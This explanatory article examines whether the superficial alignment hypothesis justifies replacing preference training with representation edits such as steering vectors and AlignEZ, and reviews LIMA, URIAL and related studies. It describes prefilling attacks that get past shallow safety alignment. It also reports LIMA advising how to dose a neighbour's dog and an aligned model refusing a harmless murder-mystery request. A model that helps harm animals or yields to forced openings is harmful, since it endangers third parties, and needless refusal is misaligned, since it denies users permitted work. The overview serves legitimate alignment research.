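# The superficial alignment hypothesis as a case for aligning language models by editing their representations

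## Alignment training, representation edits and the argument that links them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers turn such a network into an assistant in two stages. Pretraining, by far the longer stage, fits the network to an enormous body of text. Alignment training then makes it answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and alignment training mostly teaches it a manner of answering. Some researchers conclude that if alignment training changes so little, a developer could get the same result by leaving the network's weights alone and adjusting some of the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs. Other researchers accept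 the hypothesis but take it as a warning, and others think it is false.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer, since one question often follows another on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from helping a user safely. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) lists the usual failures: repeating the question, inventing more questions, adding background to the question, and answering in a rambling or unhelpful way. None of these failures shows that the model lacks the answer, which is much of the reason the superficial alignment hypothesis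 seems plausible at first.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step of alignment training. People or other models write example prompts with good answers, and training adjusts the base model's weights to make each token of the answer more probable given the tokens before it. The task is still next-token prediction, but on different text. To build the InstructGPT models at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for this step. Open recipes have since grown much larger. The SFT stage in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.15 million conversations from the recipe for OLMo 3, an open family of models, for a total of about 4 billion tokens over two passes.

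People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one, and preference training uses these judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare answers that the fine-tuned model gives to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the labelers' choice. Under the commonly used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer is the logistic function of the first score minus the second. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. The objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the fine-tuned model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues,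 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is reliable only on answers resembling its training data, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. So if RLHF changes a model only a little, that is partly because the objective penalizes every departure from the starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The reward therefore equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt,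 so DPO can compute its loss from the models' probabilities alone. For each pair, DPO measures how much the model in training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer above its value in a frozen reference copy, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and multiplies the difference by β. The logistic function turns the result into a probability that a labeler would choose the preferred answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. At the start the two copies agree, so the probability is one half for every pair. Training then makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

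DPO is simpler than RLHF, but in its standard form it still updates the model's weights and needs labeled pairs, 270,000 of them in the recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* follows. This is modest compared with pretraining. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), an overview of current training, puts RLHF at 100 million to 10 billion tokens. The same overview counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as part of alignment training today. That method rewards answers whose correctness can be checked objectively, such as the result of a calculation, and it is much less obvious that it teaches the model a style. The hypothesis was proposed in 2023 with instruction tuning and RLHF in mind.

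### Hidden states and what it means to edit them

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen of them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains this process for readers from psychology. At each layer, the model computes a vector, usually of a thousand numbers or more, for every position in the text. This vector is called the hidden state, representation or activation, and it can draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running total of the layers' results, called the residual stream. To predict the next token, the model takes the vector at the last position after the final layer and compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable the token.

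A representation edit changes hidden states while the model runs and leaves the original weights as they are. The simplest edit adds a fixed vector. *VIAS* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model towards several values at once, writes it as

h ← h + αv

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v a direction and α the strength of the push. The model repeats the addition at every token it generates, and the later layers work on the altered state exactly as they would on any other.

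The direction v is a steering vector, which researchers usually find by comparing hidden states. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the technique, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtracts the second hidden state from the first. Later methods average over more text. They record hidden states on answers that show the wanted behaviour and on answers that lack it, then take the difference between the two means. None of these methods updates the model's weights, so *VIAS* describes steering as needing far less compute than fine-tuning.

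A learned representation edit is trained with gradients, but it has very few numbers to train. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, train either a constant vector or a pair of narrow matrices whose output depends on the incoming hidden state. Their loss has the same form as DPO's, and the model's weights stay frozen. The edits have between 256 and 16,384 trainable numbers, while most of the models have billions of weights. A developer can switch such an edit off, but can undo retraining only if someone kept the old weights.

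*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, however, that although the same vector can be added in any context, its influence on the next token depends on the hidden state it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum.

### The hypothesis, and three words that describe it

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*. They wrote that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model has been trained on encyclopedia articles, forum arguments, exam papers and how-to guides, and it can continue a text in the style of any of them. On this account, alignment training teaches it which style to use with users. Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should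 be enough to teach it. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still presents the hypothesis as a "dominant perspective" on what fine-tuning does, but it is loosely defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody has precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters offer unrelated kinds of evidence and critics attack their own readings of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) break it into three claims: that all knowledge comes from pretraining, that later training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and that a few examples bring a model to its best performance on a task. The first claim is stronger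 than the original hypothesis, which says that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

The argument is loose partly because researchers describe the effect of alignment training as superficial, small or shallow, which are different properties.

A change is superficial if it affects a model's style but not its knowledge. Lin and colleagues give "Thank" and "However" as typical of the tokens that alignment training teaches. A model that has learned to say "Thank you for asking!" before answering "the Chihuahua" has changed superficially, because the knowledge behind that answer was in the model before alignment training.

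A change to a model is small if little data, few parameters or few bits are enough to specify it. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains an adapter, a set of added parameters that makes up less than 1% of the model's total. The adapter's small size does not restrict it to teaching style.

A change is shallow if it mainly affects the first words of a reply or is easy to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, define shallow safety alignment as training that changes a model's probabilities mainly over the very first tokens of its output, enough to produce a basic refusal. In their example, a user asks how to build a bomb and makes the model open its reply by agreeing to give a detailed guide. After that opening, the model is far more likely to write out the instructions.

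A change to a model can have one of these properties without the others. Memorising a short password changes a model only slightly, but it adds knowledge. A habit of answering in strict verse is purely a matter of style, yet it might take many examples to teach, show in every line of a reply and survive a good deal of further training. Evidence that alignment training makes only a small change therefore cannot by itself show that the change is superficial.

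### The argument for cheap edits

In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) propose editing hidden states instead of training, because preference data and fine-tuning are expensive and alignment seems mainly to bring out what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that in many settings a base model can already produce the wanted behaviour, but not reliably, and that part of preference training then consists of getting the model to express it. The full argument that edits could replace preference training has five premises.

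1. Alignment training mostly selects a style of answering.
2. A change that is small in the output is also small inside the model.
3. A few examples are enough to find that internal change.
4. Applying it gives answers as good as those that preference training gives.
5. Answers as good on ordinary prompts amount to alignment as good in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.

The second premise does not follow from the first. A refusal may differ from a compliant answer by only two words at the start, "I cannot", but to decide whether to write them, the model must tell a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it. In Laubrock's distinction, training might change what a model represents about a request, or only how it turns that representation into an answer. Some mathematics does support the second premise. *MetaSteer* (2026) explains that the gap in log-probability between two candidate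 tokens is the inner product of the final hidden state with the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Pushing the state along that difference widens the gap fastest, so one can picture DPO as roughly a shift in a single direction. But this is exact only at the position where the preferred and rejected answers first diverge, and another pair of tokens has another direction, whereas the premise requires one direction, or a handful, to work across many prompts.

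Finding the change from examples (premise 3) is also difficult, because the mean difference between two sets of answers includes everything in which the sets differ. If the good answers are also longer, the vector will reflect length as well as quality. *VIAS* raises a related problem with steering by several values at once. The vectors for different values can be nearly parallel, and then no reweighting of them yields a new direction.

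Premise 4 is the easiest to test, since one can apply an edit and compare the answers, and the argument usually stops there. Premise 5 mostly goes unstated, but the claim that edits can replace preference training depends on it. Developers also use preference training to make models refuse harmful requests, and some users work hard to get around the refusals. Matching DPO on requests for recipes and cover letters doesn't test whether an edit can make a model refuse harmful requests and keep refusing when users try to get around it.

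People who favour edits as a replacement accept all five premises, though they accept the fifth mostly by implication. Those who take the hypothesis as a warning accept the first and reject the fifth. Qi and colleagues, who link their own finding to the hypothesis, belong to this second group. They reason that if the effect of safety training is confined to the opening words of a reply, an attacker only needs to displace those words. In their view, a developer can infer little about a model's behaviour under attack from its good behaviour on ordinary prompts, whether training or an edit produced it. As a remedy, they propose training that reaches further into the reply.

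A third group rejects the first premise. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that superficial changes contribute a great deal to alignment but are not all of it. If that is right, an edit that supplies only the style leaves out part of what the model learned in training.

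If premise 1 is false, there is one less reason to believe the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, since an edit might do more than set a style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length instead of style. Their claim is that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to reach high performance on many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. On that reading, a model could gain real skill from a small change. An advocate of edits could start from this version of the hypothesis, though a short program need not take the form of a vector added at one layer.

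## The evidence that alignment training mostly changes style

Most of the evidence for the first premise dates from 2023 and 2024. Some researchers gave a base model far less alignment training than usual, or none, and measured the quality of its answers. Others compared a base model with its aligned version, token by token, to see where they differed. All of these models are now old, and the most favourable results, from 2023, hold up less well on newer models.

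### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested their prediction that a small set of examples is enough. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning or preference data. The questions ranged widely, but the answers had to be similar in style. The researchers took 400 examples from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Much of the filtering was for style. For example, they removed Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

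Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the April 2023 versions of five other models. For each of 300 prompts, a worker saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and either picked the better one or said that neither was significantly better. Workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

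These percentages count ties as successes for LIMA, which a hostile forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, soon complained about. The post also gives LIMA's win and loss rates. The last column here is the net win rate, the percentage of comparisons LIMA won minus the percentage it lost.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | +27 |
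| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | +9 |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | −30 |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | −39 |

LIMA's result against GPT-4 is respectable for 1,000 examples, but excluding ties, it loses about three times as often as it wins.

LIMA's win over DaVinci003 attracted attention because DaVinci003 had been through RLHF and LIMA had not. But the two models also had different pretraining, and LIMA may have started from a better base model. Only Alpaca 65B shares LIMA's base model, LLaMA, which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an earlier project. LIMA clearly beat it, so 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved the model more than 52,000 less carefully chosen ones. Zhou and colleagues did not give the same LLaMA preference training and compare the results, so their experiments don't show whether preference training adds anything.

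"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports smaller experiments that fit the premise fairly well. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and used ChatGPT to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Making the filtered dataset up to 16 times larger did not raise it. This is roughly what one would expect if the model was learning a style and could learn it quickly, though a helpfulness grade might easily miss a gain in a particular skill.

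The experiment with conversations is more striking. Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had only one question and answer, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example conversations and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations are surely too few to teach a model how conversation works, so most of the ability was probably already in the base model.

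The forum post's main complaint is that LIMA reported no results on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects) or tests of whether code runs. One reader called the critique overstated and trusted human judges more than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly made. Another pointed out that alignment training rarely improves a model's MMLU score. If so, that supports the hypothesis, which implies that such scores should hardly change. Running MMLU on LLaMA before and after the fine-tuning would have been an easy way to check.

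The evidence on safety is thin. The training set included 13 examples in which the assistant fully or partly refuses a request. LIMA replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and wanted to slip something into its food that would "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for administering it. The forum post objects that the researchers chose most of these prompts themselves and never tried them on the rival models, so nobody knows whether 80% was good for the time. Zhou and colleagues admit that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often lead to a weak answer from LIMA. Their results therefore support the first premise for ordinary requests but give very little support to the fifth, which concerns hostile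 ones.

### Training on the wrong data

Fine-tuning can make a base model follow instructions even with much worse data than LIMA's. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the questions from the LIMA dataset and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on the answers alone. A model judge compared each result with the same base model fine-tuned on both questions and answers, so a 50% win rate would have meant equal quality. Llama 2 trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, while the base model without any fine-tuning won 2.4% against the same opponent. For OLMo the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

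A model can learn to answer questions without seeing any during fine-tuning because the base model can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to some other instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. But the base model gives helpful answers of any kind a lower probability than the rambling continuations it usually produces. Training that makes helpful answers in general more probable is enough to make the right one the most probable.

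Hewitt and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on one narrow task at a time, using answers that would be bad replies to almost any request, and tested it on general instructions. After training on 571 poems, the model won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. The win rate was 23.7% after training on grade-school maths problems, 16.9% for short Python programs and 14.6% for recipes. Only training on chess games failed, with a win rate of 2.1%. Asked how the US states got their names, the chess model produced another game of chess, while the other four attempted an answer. The maths model's answers to general questions often ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how the maths dataset marks a final result, but otherwise mostly looked normal.

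This is good evidence that the ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining. It fits less well with the idea that alignment training teaches a style. If the model learned its style from the examples, training on poems should make it answer in verse, but for most requests it doesn't. The training seems to make the model respond to requests at all, while the manner of the response seems to come from somewhere else.

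A 23% win rate is also a modest result, because the answers usually lost to those of a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Hewitt and colleagues also note that developers increasingly mix instructions and answers into pretraining data, so a supposed base model may already have had some alignment training. They could not rule this out for Llama 2, so they included OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally added such data. The similar results reduce the concern for these experiments, but it is greater for newer models. If pretraining already includes thousands of assistant conversations, it is unsurprising that a model learns to be an assistant during pretraining.

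### Comparing two models token by token

Win rates describe only the finished answer. In their study of base models, Lin and colleagues examined each token in the answer. They measured the token-distribution shift, which is the difference between the next-token probabilities of a base model and its aligned version after the same preceding text. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give a prompt to the aligned model and record its reply, taking the most probable token each time.
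2. At each position in the reply, give the base model the same prompt and the aligned model's reply up to that point.
3. Rank every token in the vocabulary by the probability that the base model assigns to it, and find the rank of the token that the aligned model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 prompts. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the aligned model, the chosen token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The other 7.8% of positions count as shifted, so a reply of 300 tokens has about 23 that the base model would have been unlikely to produce. The paper reports a shifted share of 5% to 7% across three pairs of models. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023),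 a short web summary, gives 5% to 8%, which agrees better with the Llama 2 figure.

The shifted tokens are mostly words such as "Hello", "Great" and "glad", "Here" at the start of a list, or the first piece of "Remember" before a closing reminder. The tokens that carry the facts are mostly unshifted. The two models' predictions also get closer as the reply goes on. The base model gives a steadily higher probability to the aligned model's choices, close to 1 by the end of some replies, and soon after the fifth token it ranks those choices better than fifth on average. Some of this comes from the method, because the base model is continuing a reply that the aligned model started.

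"Cannot", "sorry" and "However" are also on the list, and Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety disclaimers as stylistic, along with greetings. They are stylistic if style means how the words look on the page. But a user who asks for something dangerous and gets "I cannot" has received a different answer, so one could equally call a refusal a change in what the model does.

The counts also provide little evidence about the effects of preference training in particular, which the case for replacing it with edits depends on. Of the three aligned models, only Llama-2-chat had been through RLHF, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues always compared an aligned model with its base, so they could not separate the shifts caused by RLHF from those already caused by supervised fine-tuning.

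Hewitt and colleagues raise a more general objection. They suggest that a weak chess engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and that working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. Similarly, a low count of shifted tokens shows that alignment training changes few choices, but not that those changes are simple.

To find out, they tried to write the changes down by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a second probability computed from fixed rules, and rescaled the results to sum to one:

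p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

where w is a candidate token and x the text so far. There are three rules. The first makes the end of the reply more probable as the reply gets longer. The second raises or lowers the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, whatever the context. It makes "I", "We" and "should" less probable, for instance, because the base model used them to refuse requests for no good reason. The third penalises any token that the reply already contains.

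With these rules and no training, Llama 2's win rate against its instruction-tuned version rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing the first rule lowered the rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%. Hewitt and colleagues are open about the quality of the answers. All three samples they print are coherent, but only one is really good. The rules mainly stop the base model from rambling and repeating itself, which makes its answers passable but no better.

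The second rule is the most relevant to the argument about edits, because adding a constant vector to the final hidden state also raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount (ignoring a rescaling step that most models apply before scoring). A steering vector at the very end of the network could therefore do roughly what the second rule does. It could not reproduce the other two rules, which depend on the reply's length and the words it already contains.

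### Prompting instead of training

If alignment training changes so little, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, an in-context alignment method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts a fixed text before every question to show the model how to behave. The 1,011-token text begins with a description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant, borrowed largely from Llama-2-chat, followed by three questions with answers.

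The researchers wrote the answers with great attention to style. Each one opens by engaging with the question, lists its points by number where that suits, and closes with a friendly summary. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole some money. The answer refuses, but it also sympathises with the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better to do.

GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated answers to 200 harmful or adversarial prompts for safety. With a bare template, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 2.90. Examples with plain answers raised its average to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, not far below the 4.47 of Llama-2-7b-chat. With better base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after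 official fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF.

The jump from 3.18 to 4.33 is the most direct evidence for style, since both prompts used examples and differed mainly in how the answers read. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because URIAL also adds the description of the assistant. But clarity and engagement are largely matters of style, and model judges tend to reward style anyway. Llama-2-7b's safety score rose even more, from 1.57 with the bare template to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 when Lin and colleagues used eight examples instead of three.

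They also found cases where training had made responses worse. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the official fine-tuned version denied that the name had changed. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Even so, Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training. They expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents, which make up much of what people now use language models for, may still need training.

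Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a base model can produce the same answers as its aligned version, rather than just answers that score equally well. They first looked at variety, because earlier researchers had found that aligned models give less varied answers to the same question. They used 434 short questions on contested subjects and 50 open-ended requests, many of them for advice. For each open-ended request, they drew five answers from the base model and checked what each contained that the aligned model's answer left out. Most of the omitted content was not useful. On the contested questions, the base model tended to say yes or no, while the aligned model usually presented both sides. One aligned answer often covered points that were spread across several base answers.

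Lake and colleagues describe this as filtering and gathering material that the base model already produces. Their description is fair and supports the view that the knowledge comes from pretraining. But calling the change "style" stretches the word a little, because combining the useful parts of five patchy answers into a single good one is a more substantial change than adding a greeting.

They then tried to reproduce the aligned model's answers by prompting the base model. The most successful prompts included similar questions with the aligned model's answers as examples, and a GPT-4 summary of the aligned model's answer to the question being asked. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. On the open-ended requests, the base model's answers had a similarity of 0.33 to the aligned model's, compared with an average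 of 0.34 between two answers from the aligned model to the same question. On the contested questions the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

The base model came about as close to the aligned model as the aligned model came to itself, but it was given a summary of what to say, and the experiment was partly meant to find out whether it would know that already. Lake and colleagues also counted the closest of five attempts, reasoning that they only needed to show that some of the base model's answers come close. The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter base model can write in the aligned model's manner when given a summary. It is weaker evidence that the model would have picked the same content by itself. They had also left coding, rewriting and summarising out of the open-ended set, so the result covers the kind of question where the hypothesis was most likely to hold.

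### Newer models and harder tests

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the URIAL experiment on more models and on MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 scores a model's replies to a question and a follow-up. The paper compared each base model, prompted with URIAL, with the developer's official aligned version. These are some of the scores.

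| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: aligned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL beats the developer's alignment training for only two of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues had reported URIAL's wins on the same two models. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scores barely higher than Llama-2-70B with URIAL, while the aligned version improves by more than a point and a half. Either alignment training got better between the two generations, or it began to do something that URIAL's three examples can't.

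The low scores on follow-up questions are partly due to URIAL's examples, which all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, closing a little under half of the gap to the aligned version.

They also found that some of URIAL's performance came from its decoding settings, the rules for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of zero, which means always taking the most probable token, and a penalty on repeated tokens much like the third rule of Hewitt and colleagues. With the same settings and no examples, the base version of a later Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first question, and URIAL raised the score only to 7.00.

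This result partly supports the hypothesis, since a base model with sensible settings follows instructions fairly well by itself. But it also shows a change that counts of shifted tokens miss. The base model's answers got much worse as the temperature rose and it sampled less probable tokens, while the aligned model's answers stayed good at every setting. Training had apparently moved probability away from bad continuations, and a method that compares only token ranks records no change if the best token was already ranked first.

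Adding good examples to the prompt raised first-question scores until it held somewhere between 10 and 30, after which the scores levelled off. Searching for the most useful examples to add worked better and raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81 with six examples, still short of the aligned version's 8.27. The style of the examples mattered a great deal in these tests. The later Mistral-7B scored 6.94 with URIAL's answers and no questions, almost as much as with both, but only 4.13 when each question was paired with an answer from a different kind of task. The 6.94 score is consistent with what Hewitt and colleagues found when they trained on answers alone.

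Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the same examples. On the first question, the later Mistral-7B did about equally well with prompting and fine-tuning for up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. With 4,000 examples, it came close to the developer's own aligned version on both the first question and follow-up questions, although none of the training examples had a follow-up. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting when there were few examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up on the first question.

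URIAL's failure on newer models therefore counts more against prompting than against the hypothesis. Fine-tuning on a tiny dataset of four thousand examples, without any preference training, brought a base model most of the way to a commercial developer's result. This gives only limited support to representation edits, because fine-tuning could change every weight in the model. An edit leaves the weights alone, as a prompt does, and the prompt fell short.

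Zhao and colleagues tested instruction following but not safety. None of these studies covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is a harder case for the hypothesis.

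## Methods that replace preference training with representation edits

A representation edit can change the numbers that a base model computes from its input text, while a prompt like URIAL's can change only the text. Such edits might therefore still work on newer models, where URIAL fell short. Since 2023, researchers have proposed them as less resource-intensive substitutes for preference training. Among the methods below, only AlignEZ is justified by appeal to the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is also the only one that needs no outside judgement about which answers are better.

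### A steering vector in two dimensions

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a steering vector works. Suppose that at some layer a model's states on two preferred answers are (5, 1) and (1, 3), and its states on the dispreferred answers to the same questions are (1, 2) and (1, 0). The preferred states have a mean of (3, 2) and the dispreferred ones a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference:

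v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1)

With a strength α of 0.5, the developer adds (1, 0.5) to the state at every token, so a state of (1, 3) becomes (2, 3.5).

One pair of answers differs by (4, −1) and the other by (0, 3), so their average, (2, 1), matches neither. Averaging is right if the difference between the pairs is mostly noise. But if good answers to different questions differ from bad ones in different ways, a single vector will improve some answers and make others worse. The developer also adds the same vector to states that already resemble those of preferred answers, and a large edit can move them well past the target.

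### AlignEZ: directions from the model's own answers

Adila and colleagues cite LIMA and the URIAL study as evidence that alignment training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. They reason that if a base model has learned enough to produce good answers, it may also be able to distinguish them from bad ones, so people would not need to label them. Their method, AlignEZ, uses the base model's own answers as preference data and involves no gradient training. It finds the directions for its representation edits in five steps.

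1. Ask the base model what a helpful assistant's answer to a question should be like, then ask the same about a harmful assistant. The adjectives depend on the task. For writing, the contrast is between a "creative" assistant and a "dull and boring" one.
2. Have the model answer the question twice, once to fit each description.
3. Throw out pairs whose answers have very similar hidden states, since a base model often strays from the description.
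4. At each layer, take the vector at the last token of every answer, and subtract the harmful answer's vector from the helpful one's.
5. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the collected differences.

SVD finds a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences each one accounts for. A steering vector keeps only the average difference, while SVD also keeps directions along which the differences vary from pair to pair, like those in the example above.

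AlignEZ then selects directions separately for each query. To add helpful content, it keeps directions that are perpendicular to the query's own vector or point away from it. To remove harmful content, for instance when a user tries to get around the model's refusals, it keeps directions that point the same way as the query's vector. For each direction θ that it keeps, the edit is

x ← x + α σ(⟨x, θ⟩) θ

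Here x is the output of a layer's feed-forward block, which the model adds to the residual stream, and ⟨x, θ⟩ is the component of x along θ. For removal, α is −1 and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For boosting, α is 1 and σ is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

If x = (3, 1) and θ = (1, 0), the component of x along θ is 3. Removal subtracts this component and leaves (0, 1). Boosting adds tanh(3), which is almost 1, and gives about (4, 1). If the first number in x is −0.5 instead of 3, removal does nothing, while boosting adds tanh(−0.5), about −0.46, and gives about (−0.96, 1).

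Boosting therefore amplifies a state's component along θ, whether it is positive or negative. A steering vector pushes every state towards the helpful answers, but AlignEZ pushes a state that leans away from θ even further away. SVD also doesn't determine which end of θ is the helpful one, because θ and −θ describe the same line equally well, and none of the published steps determines it afterwards. It is unclear, then, why boosting should make answers more helpful. Perhaps it makes the model more decisive along the lines where its helpful and harmful answers differ.

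Adila and colleagues prove that a simpler version of their procedure, which leaves out σ and edits only the last layer, shrinks the harmful components of a state and enlarges the helpful ones on average. The proof assumes much of what one would want to show, namely that each direction mainly captures one harmful or helpful concept, with random noise for the rest.

AlignEZ scores each layer by how much of the query's vector lies along the selected directions, then edits the five layers with the highest scores. Adila and colleagues say they picked five "arbitrarily", and they used it for every model, from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

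### What AlignEZ achieves

The main experiment tested AlignEZ on four base models, using three kinds of ordinary request and JailbreakBench, a set of hostile prompts. GPT-4 compared each edited model's answers with those of the unedited base model. The table gives the net win rates, with those of contrastive activation addition (CAA) in brackets. CAA adds a single steering vector, as in the two-dimensional example. Adila and colleagues computed this vector from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

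| Base model | Maths and coding | Commonsense reasoning | Writing | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +2.6 (−2.2) | +3.3 (−3.9) | +7.5 (−5.6) | −2.2 (−11.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +19.9 (−9.1) | +7.2 (+23.3) | +4.4 (+1.4) | +3.3 (+6.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 (+43.0) | +12.1 (−11.6) | +8.7 (+31.0) | +9.2 (−1.0) |
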